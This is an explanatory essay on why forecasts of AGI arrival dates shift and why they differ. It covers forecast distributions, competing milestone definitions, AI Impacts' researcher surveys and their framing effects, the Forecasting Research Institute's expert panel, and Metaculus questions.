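# Why forecasts of AGI dates keep moving, and why forecasters disagree

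## What an AGI date forecast states, and how it can change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders and independent research groups publish estimates of when it will arrive, which people in the field call "timelines". These dates have moved a great deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that surveyed AI researchers collectively put a closely related milestone at 2061 in 2016, at 2060 in 2022 and at 2047 in 2023. Some individuals have moved further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected AGI around 2070 in 2018, in 2027 by the end of 2022, and at the end of 2030 in January 2026. These dates come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines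 forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which loosely reconstructs the 2018 figure from a related prediction. By April 2026 he had moved his date for the full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

### One distribution, several dates

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster divides 100% probability among the years in which a milestone might arrive, perhaps reserving some for "never", and the single year in a headline summarizes this distribution. For example, a hypothetical forecaster at the end of 2026 considers only five arrival years possible.

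| Arrival year | Probability | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 30% |
| 2030 | 15% | 45% |
| 2035 | 15% | 60% |
| 2045 | 25% | 85% |
| 2080 | 15% | 100% |

A newspaper could report the same forecast as any of three years. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, is 2035. The mean, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, is 2041.

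They differ because the distribution has a long right tail. AGI cannot arrive before today, but it could be many decades off. Eli Lifland's forecast in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has this shape. He gave full coding automation a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085, so his 10th percentile is five years before his median, while his 90th is more than fifty years after it.

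The mean, median and mode also respond differently when a forecaster's beliefs change. If the invented forecaster moves the last 15% of probability from 2080 to 2180, the mean moves 15 years later while the mode and median stay the same. Any probability on "never" leaves the mean without a finite value, which is a good reason to publish medians. But moving six percentage points from 2035 to 2028 makes the median five years earlier, at 2030, and the mean only five months earlier. The example exaggerates this jump because it uses only five widely spaced years, but any distribution with little probability around its middle behaves similarly. A median that drops by years may therefore reflect a modest change in belief.

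The best-known confusion of mode and median concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027. That year was the authors' mode when they published, but their medians for AGI were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

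A survey's analysts have to construct the distribution from many people's answers. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

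### What is supposed to arrive

"AGI" has no agreed definition, so careful forecasters replace it with a milestone of their own. The table lists five of these milestones, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Milestone | Condition for reaching it | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AI Futures Project |
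| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | AI Futures Project |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work | AI Futures Project |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
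| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | For every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than humans | Grace and colleagues |

A SAR must qualify as an AC and also have what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. It therefore cannot arrive before an AC. TED-AI extends the requirement from AI research to cognitive work in general. The project's working test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months of preparation. HLMI also covers physical work and requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people. Both survey milestones concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it. The instructions to respondents included "Think feasibility, not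 adoption."

FAOL comes last mainly because of how people answer. By definition it is hardly harder than HLMI, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, but the researchers whose answers gave 2047 for HLMI gave 2116 for FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey the 50% date for FAOL was 122 years away, also far later than the date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They note that the FAOL question came after questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume science continues "without major negative disruption". Some respondents may also have pictured physical labour when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Since two terms with nearly the same meaning produced dates about seventy years apart, comparing any two dates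 without their definitions can be misleading.

The order of difficulty also doesn't determine how many years separate one milestone from the next. The AI Futures Project thinks a SAR would bring about TED-AI fairly soon by speeding up AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that people with long timelines usually dispute this link, because they think progress beyond AI research has to wait for outside factors, such as collecting data in other fields.

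### Two forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). In June 2026 it published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027.

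The two dates are 23 years apart partly because the systems are defined differently. A SAR has to master only one field. The panel's AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists were also forecasting when most of them would agree that such a system exists.

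The forecasts also depend on different conditions. The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40%. Under the same assumption, the panel's 75% date is 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057. This calculation is rough, because medians taken over different people do not strictly multiply. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development.

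These differences do not explain the whole gap. TED-AI is much closer to the panel's AGI than a SAR is, and Lifland and colleagues gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. By the same rough multiplication, the panel's median expert gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. The panel answered in April and May, months before the November report on faster AI progress at Anthropic that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast. But people who had read that report also disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%.

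### Models, judgements and mixtures

In a judgement-based forecast, such as a survey answer or one of the panel's figures, a person states a date or probability directly after weighing whatever seems relevant. A model-based forecast calculates the date from explicit inputs and equations. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, is an example. An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's view after adjusting a model's result for what the model leaves out.

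Forecasts based on models can differ greatly from forecasts based on judgement. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts current around 2022, and its staff weighted each one by how much they trusted it. The weighted median was 2089 for the model-based forecasts and 2045 for the judgement-based ones. Several of the models put much of their probability centuries away, and Epoch AI inferred that the people making judgements used information or reasoning that none of the models included.

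In January 2026, Lifland adjusted his model's dates in both directions. His all-things-considered date for an AC was about a year and a half later than the model's, chiefly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found and because it left out possible shortages of training data. His date for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model predicted progress that was too slow by omitting the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

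The models also depend on judgement. The AI Futures Project states that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". For its original model, it had to choose a value for the time horizon an AC would need. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does.

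### Seven ways a date can move

When a published date changes, the obvious reading is that the forecaster has learned something about AI. That is one possibility out of several.

- New evidence can arrive: in July 2022 Lifland moved his median for transformative AI (AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution) from about 2060 to about 2050, having badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU.
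- Forecasters can change a model or a parameter: the AI Futures Project's rebuilt model of December 2025 moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later, and the group attributed more of its change of view to better modelling than to new evidence.
- The definition can change: Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier model gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, later moved to 2040 partly because, as Epoch AI recounts, she lowered the bar for what counts.
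- Different people can answer: researchers whose undergraduate education was in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others in the 2023 survey, so a new mix of respondents could shift the total without anyone changing their mind.
- Time can pass without the milestone: if 2028 ends with no arrival and no other news, the invented forecaster above has to spread the lost 30% over the remaining years in proportion, and the median moves from 2035 to 2045.
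- A condition can change: Mowshowitz notes that a pause or an agreed slowdown would lengthen timelines, so a forecaster who stops assuming "no deliberate slowdown" will give a later date with the same view of the technology.
- The press can misreport a forecast: by the AI Futures Project's account, the *Guardian* and other newspapers compared the old mode of 2027 with a median-style output of the new model, and presented as Kokotajlo's view a website display that used Lifland's parameters.

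Several of these can happen at once, and the forecaster may not be able to separate them. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 and named an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic as the main reason. He added that the argument had probably convinced him because events had already shaped his intuitions. One such event was a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large bodies of text. So the change in his forecast may have been partly a response to evidence.

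### Checking a forecast before its date

Some old forecasts can now be checked. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, which did not happen. A forecast with a median of 2050 can't be checked this way yet. Even if AGI arrived in 2035, that would not refute the forecast, because the forecaster may have given a fair chance to arrival by then. Judging a forecaster's probabilities properly takes many resolved forecasts, and the arrival of AGI is a single event.

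That leaves intermediate results, which a forecaster predicted would come before the milestone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares one-year predictions with outcomes. The median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. For the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did the same for their own scenario and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They calculated that if the 65% pace continued, the scenario's progression from full coding automation to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They did not expect it to continue, because they thought growth in computing power and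 staff would slow, so they needed another forecast to turn the score into a date.

Near-term results may also not show whose long-term forecast is better, because people who disagree about later years can make similar near-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel and members of the public how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours, and by May METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. For eight-hour tasks, which are less than three times as long, the experts' median date was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

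## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The dates of 2061, 2060 and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) come from one questionnaire, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace has led it since 2016 at AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI. Each round goes to people who recently published at leading AI venues, and the questions have hardly changed, so the rounds can be compared.

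### Four rounds of one questionnaire

The table gives the year by which the combined answers reach a 50% chance of HLMI, and the equivalent year for full automation of labour (FAOL), the version of the question that asks about occupations.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

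The response rates come from AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), in which Grace answers criticisms of the survey's methods. She says only that the 2016 rate was somewhat higher than the 2023 rate.

Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by only one year, and even that change is uncertain. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues explain that later changes to the code and data cleaning shifted it to 2060. Over the same six years the FAOL date moved 26 years later. Someone who followed only the FAOL question, which is about occupations, would have concluded that researchers had become much more sceptical, even though their answers to the HLMI question, which is about tasks, had hardly changed.

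AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The subtitle suggests that dates moved earlier again, but at least one forecast seems to have moved later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that these respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, while the 2023 respondents had expected this in 2050. The answers were 21 months old when published, so they predate the progress of 2025 and 2026.

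### The fall from 2060 to 2047

AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey in October, fourteen months after the previous one. In between, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and two widely signed open letters warned about AI. These events may have contributed to the 13-year fall in the HLMI date, but the sample also changed. In 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents nearly quadrupled. The date could have fallen because the new respondents had expected HLMI sooner all along.

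Grace and colleagues report that the wider pool of respondents had no notable effect on opinion. The 11-year gap between respondents educated in Asia and the rest allows a rough check. If nobody in the 2022 sample had been educated in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had, the date would have fallen by about 11 years, still less than the actual 13. The real change in the mix was surely much smaller, so it probably explains a year or two of the fall at most. This check covers only one characteristic, and others could add to the effect.

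Both rounds also included questions about 32 specific tasks, and the predicted dates for these moved much less. On average they came one year earlier, with 21 moving earlier and 11 moving later. Researchers seem to have revised their view of human-level AI more than their view of the steps towards it. If they had become more optimistic about everything, nearly all of the task dates would probably have moved earlier. Part of the difference, though, is that most of the tasks were predicted to be less than ten years away, so their dates had little room to move.

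The median date for HLMI fell thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047. Most of that fall was probably a real change of opinion, but a smaller one than thirteen years suggests. By Adamczewski's reading, the combined 2023 curve passes 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. A straight line between those points gives about a 56% chance of HLMI by 2060, and the true figure is somewhat higher because the curve climbs faster early in that stretch. In 2022 the chance by 2060 was 50%, so the researchers may have raised their probability for that year by only ten percentage points or so. The median moved a long way because the curve is fairly flat there. The date for a 10% chance moved by two years, from 2029 to 2027.

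The survey doesn't show what caused the change, because respondents gave no reasons for their dates. Their answers would look the same whether they had reasoned carefully from GPT-4's abilities or been swayed by general excitement about chatbots.

### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, 1,714 respondents gave dates for the HLMI question, 774 others gave dates for the FAOL question, and the rest answered neither. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold the same opinions on average. The 69-year gap between their dates therefore comes from the questions rather than from differences between the groups. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

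The questions that precede the FAOL question may matter as much as its definition. Respondents were first asked about four particular occupations, then asked to name an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and then asked to date the automation of all occupations. Having just thought of a job they think is hard to automate, they may well base their date on that job, whereas people who read "every task" have no such example in mind. The most common answers fell under computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), so many respondents named work close to their own. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some people took FAOL to require employers to have adopted the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

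The way the question was framed also affected answers to all the timing questions. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and wrote down the number of years until HLMI would be that likely, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half, given the fixed-years framing, saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and wrote down the probability that HLMI would arrive within each. Both framings produce three points on the same curve, so a person with a settled view should give the same curve either way.

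They produce different curves. Adamczewski lists the raw answers from 2023, and the median answers to two comparable questions show both effects.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% |
| FAOL | 70 years | 2% |

In the HLMI row, the typical researcher asked for a year thought the chance would reach 50% in 20 years. The typical researcher asked for a probability gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance only within 40. Answers also differed for FAOL. Researchers asked for years put the 50% point 70 years away, but those asked for probabilities gave only a 10% chance within 50 years.

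The framing effect remains when the raw answers are combined into a single curve. Respondents who gave years put HLMI 17 years away, at about 2040, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, at about 2057. The headline date of 2047 lies between the two because Grace and colleagues weighted the framings equally, without knowing which is more accurate. The weighting matters because the 17-year gap between the framings is larger than the 13-year fall that drew so much attention. But the forecast would have fallen under any weighting, since even the later 2023 figure, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 answers.

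Asking for probabilities rather than years also changes forecasts for ordinary jobs, which are less remote and abstract than HLMI. Researchers asked for probabilities gave a median 50% chance that the work of retail salespeople could be fully automated by 2043. Of those asked for years, about 85% gave a date before 2043 for the same 50% chance.

Adamczewski remarks that a purist could call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. There is a good case for that description. A researcher who had worked out a distribution would give consistent answers whether asked for a year or a probability. The framing effects are large enough to suggest that many respondents have no such distribution and form an answer when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. This is also likely because the survey takes about 15 minutes and covers far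 more than timing, and only about one in ten respondents reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

However, researchers react to a given wording in much the same way from one round to the next. The FAOL date was more than sixty years later than the HLMI date in all three rounds, and asking for probabilities produced later dates each time. The change between two rounds, measured with the same wording, is therefore more trustworthy than the date from any single round.

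Respondents also seem not to realise how widely their colleagues' views vary. When Grace and colleagues asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "A lot", and 44% answered "Not much". Yet among respondents who gave their forecasts in years, the middle 70% of answers for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

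### From thousands of answers to one date

No respondent wrote down 2047. The year comes from the gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three points and then averaged. Such a curve, F(t), gives the probability of arrival by time t, and two parameters determine its shape. For points (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), they chose the parameters that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

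(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The headline date is the year in which the mean of the respondents' individual probability curves reaches 50%.

A curve with two parameters can pass through two points exactly but generally not through three. Adamczewski found that the worst fits matched two of a respondent's points and ignored the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method squares differences in probability, so this error of about ten percentage points counts as modest, even though the curve's odds are several hundred times the respondent's. Adamczewski tried a measure of error that penalises such cases, several other families of curves, and a flexible family of his own that always passes through all three points. None of these changed the combined result much, apparently because most of the original fits were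 acceptable.

The averaging matters more. Imagine three researchers who give HLMI a 5%, 20% and 95% chance of arriving by 2050. The median is 20%, but the one confident researcher pulls the mean up to 40%. If they give 30%, 90% and 100% for 2100, the median is 90%, but the one doubter pulls the mean down to 73%. A curve of medians therefore starts lower and ends higher than a curve of means, which makes the group look more certain of when HLMI will come. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and each of the four occupations.

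The mean answer about FAOL can describe a view that hardly anyone holds. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Their average falls somewhere in the middle, which reflects disagreement between two groups of researchers rather than the uncertainty of a typical researcher.

Averaging years instead of probabilities doesn't work, because there is no upper limit on how many years a respondent may write down, and a few wrote enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Statisticians have also recommended averaging odds by multiplication (the geometric mean), which gives extreme answers more weight. By that method, forecasts of 0.1% and 10% combine to about 1%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5%. But a single forecast of exactly 0% would make the combined forecast zero, and many respondents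 gave 0% or 100%.

Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the median and the flexible curves, and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight because he considers them two wordings of one question. The table compares his results from this analysis with those he computed using the original method.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
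| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116, not 2110, as the 50% date for FAOL.)

Nearly all of the 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from pooling the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski notes that when he keeps the two questions separate, his method and the original one give very similar 50% dates. The choice between mean and median mainly affects the ends of the distribution. Adding the much later FAOL answers to the HLMI answers should make the 80% date later, but the pooled date is 2103, seven years earlier than for HLMI alone, because the median gives less weight to people who think full automation is centuries away.

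Adamczewski is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, but they change almost nothing. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, although this choice has a large effect. He is moderately confident in pooling the two questions.

How responses are summarized can even reverse the direction of a trend. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median respondent in 2016 expected the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) to reach 10% after 50 years. In 2023 the median answer was 40 years, so by this measure the 10% date moved earlier. In the averaged curves, however, the 10% date for FAOL was later in 2023 than in 2016.

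For these reasons Adamczewski advises against quoting a single year. He would instead say that researchers think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103, and show how much they differ. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Published charts of the survey have shown a much narrower band around the combined curve, but that band shows how precisely a large sample estimates the average, not how much individuals differ.

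People generally don't use the survey the way he advises. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The survey is known for the result "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" largely because readers picked the earlier of two answers.

### Who replies, and what the replies rest on

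About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. If their views differ from those of the researchers who did, the survey's dates are skewed, and a larger sample would not correct that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the dates too early. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

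AI Impacts replies that it designed the survey to limit such effects. It wrote to every author it could reach, around 20,000 people, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. Based on earlier research, a mailing of that size would be expected to get a response rate of about 10%, and a comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left after discovering what the questions were about. Researchers who had given little thought to the social effects of advanced AI reported the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%.

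This is a good answer to the commenter, who was worried about the risk figures, but a less complete defence of the dates. Most of the evidence in the *FAQ* concerns opinions about danger, and a person can be relaxed about danger and still expect HLMI soon. The only evidence directly about timing is that researchers who studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee and expected HLMI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a date slightly before 2047. That correction accounts for the backgrounds of the people who didn't respond, but not for their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts offered people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of those included objections to the consequences of such research among their reasons.

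Self-selection distorts comparisons between rounds less than it distorts the dates themselves. If enthusiasts are overrepresented to the same degree each time, every date is too early by a similar amount, and the changes between rounds are still informative. Response rates in 2022 and 2023 were close enough to make this assumption plausible, but it could still be wrong if the arrival of ChatGPT changed which researchers wanted to respond.

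Even a perfect sample would only establish what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and the survey does not ask them to derive their dates from anything. The closest it comes is asking how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each of five inputs, including funding, training data and the fall in the price of computation. Respondents thought cheaper computation had mattered most, and researchers' effort and better algorithms least. But the survey does not connect these answers to their dates for HLMI, and so many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question.

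In the *FAQ*, Grace calls the dates rough estimates with little claim to reliability, and adds that individual predictions vary so much that most must be fairly inaccurate, however good the average is. She argues that governments already act on guesses about AI when they decide whether to speed it up or regulate it, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. This justifies consulting the survey when no trustworthy model exists, but it gives no reason to prefer 2047 to 2040 or 2057, the dates that the two framings produced separately.

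The survey also cannot show how individual researchers changed their forecasts, because each round uses a new sample. The fall from 2060 to 2047 might mean that most researchers moved a little or that a minority moved a lot. Distinguishing between these requires asking the same people the same questions repeatedly, as standing panels do.

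## Expert panels, superforecasters and forecasting sites

A standing panel has the same members each time, so as long as they all keep replying, a change in their average forecast cannot come from a new mix of respondents. Tracking individual members also shows changes that cancel out in the average. If 40 of 100 panelists move their date ten years earlier and another 40 move theirs ten years later, the average stays the same, and separate surveys would show no change. Organisers who know each person's earlier answers can also check, years later, whether those who changed their minds were right to do so.

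Some panel members drop out. Those who stay answer questions about AI every month, so they probably think about it more than their colleagues do and become less typical of the experts they are meant to represent.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report on the early rounds, or "waves", covers 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters also take part. Each wave has a theme, such as science or robotics, and panelists explain their forecasts in writing. Not everyone answers every wave. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022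 members of the public.

Fewer than a quarter of the experts are computer scientists, so the panel differs greatly from the researchers AI Impacts surveys. But the mix of professions seems to matter little. The institute compared the four groups of experts with one another on each question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

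Individuals differ much more. Asked what share of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI, the most optimistic quarter of experts said 50% and the least optimistic quarter said 10%. Each expert is also unsure of their own answer. The variance of the pooled forecasts is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between people's central estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variance to each, so knowing which panelist to trust would remove only about half of it.

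### The question behind 2050

LEAP's date for AGI comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year for AGI was 2050, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that the panelists will agree, and on the same assumption their median year was 2047.

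A headline such as "Experts expect AGI in 2050" omits this condition. The definition is also easy to misreport. The panelists were comparing AI with 90th-percentile professionals, but a footnote in the institute's own summary sets a considerably higher standard, describing a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

The date also depends on when experts agree that AGI has arrived. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, and expects experts to argue about it for another five years, should answer 2040. Excitement about a new product could lead experts to agree too early, but the standard is so demanding that a delay seems more likely. Because LEAP is due to end in 2028, panelists had to imagine a 2050 vote that will probably never be held.

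LEAP's first wave also asked panelists to predict a vote. They estimated what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose "rapid progress" over a slow or a moderate scenario as the best description of events. The average expert said 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post by the blogger titotal, showed why the two differ. An expert who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" is also certain that most will not. The institute corrected its wording. The AGI question avoids this error because it asks for the probability of a majority. A commenter on the post added that researchers often deliberately ask people to predict others' opinions, since respondents may be more candid that way than when stating an unpopular view as their own.

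It is new for superforecasters to give an earlier year than experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the superforecasters' median for "advanced AI" was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The definition was different and only about two dozen experts answered, so 2060 and 2047 should not be treated as one series. But within each exercise both groups faced the same question, and the superforecasters went from 14 years later than the experts to three years earlier. Todd found that the superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than the experts had, so they had more to correct.

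### What 264 people did in nine months

LEAP has asked for AGI dates only once, in wave 8, so its results can't yet show how any panelist's date has moved. But it has repeated a question from its first wave about how large AI's impact will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

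The institute compared the two waves of answers from the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both, about two-thirds of the original panel. It made the same comparison for the public.

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to the average expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which halved the gap between them and the experts, while the public fell further behind both. The superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest outcome also changed, from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026.

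The individual changes are more surprising than the averages. Over nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a level, and 11% lowered it by more than a level. About a quarter therefore changed their forecasts by more than the distance between credit cards and electricity, and they split almost evenly over the direction, although they could all follow the same news.

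Some of this movement is probably noise. Nine months later, panelists may not remember their earlier answers, so even those whose views have not changed may give different numbers. The framing effects in the AI Impacts survey suggest that such noise could be large. Asking some panelists the same question twice within a few weeks would measure it. Without such a test, the net rise is better evidence of changed opinion than the individual moves up or down.

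The next two waves covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is about catastrophes and cybercrime. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which reports the tenth wave of June and July 2026, covers what would follow if AI progress were slow or rapid. Neither gives a new AGI date, so the forecast of 2050 was made before the events of the second half of the year.

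### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts, which it combines into a "community prediction" that changes as users revise them. Journalists often quote its date for AGI, but it has two questions about that date, which use different tests for AGI.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020. To qualify, a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which it is taken for a person in a typed conversation; score at least 90% on the Winograd schema challenge, which uses sentences with ambiguous pronouns; do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam; and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

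Matthew Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened that August and sets harder conditions. According to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to expose it. It must be able to assemble a model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields and pass a programming test called APPS.

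The table gives the median at various times. The figures for early 2020, early 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The other figures up to October 2022 come from forum posts, including an April 2022 comment that gives the figures for August 2020 and October 2021.

| When recorded | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
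| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Early 2022 | 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | | November 2033 |
| Mid-March 2026 | | September 2032 |
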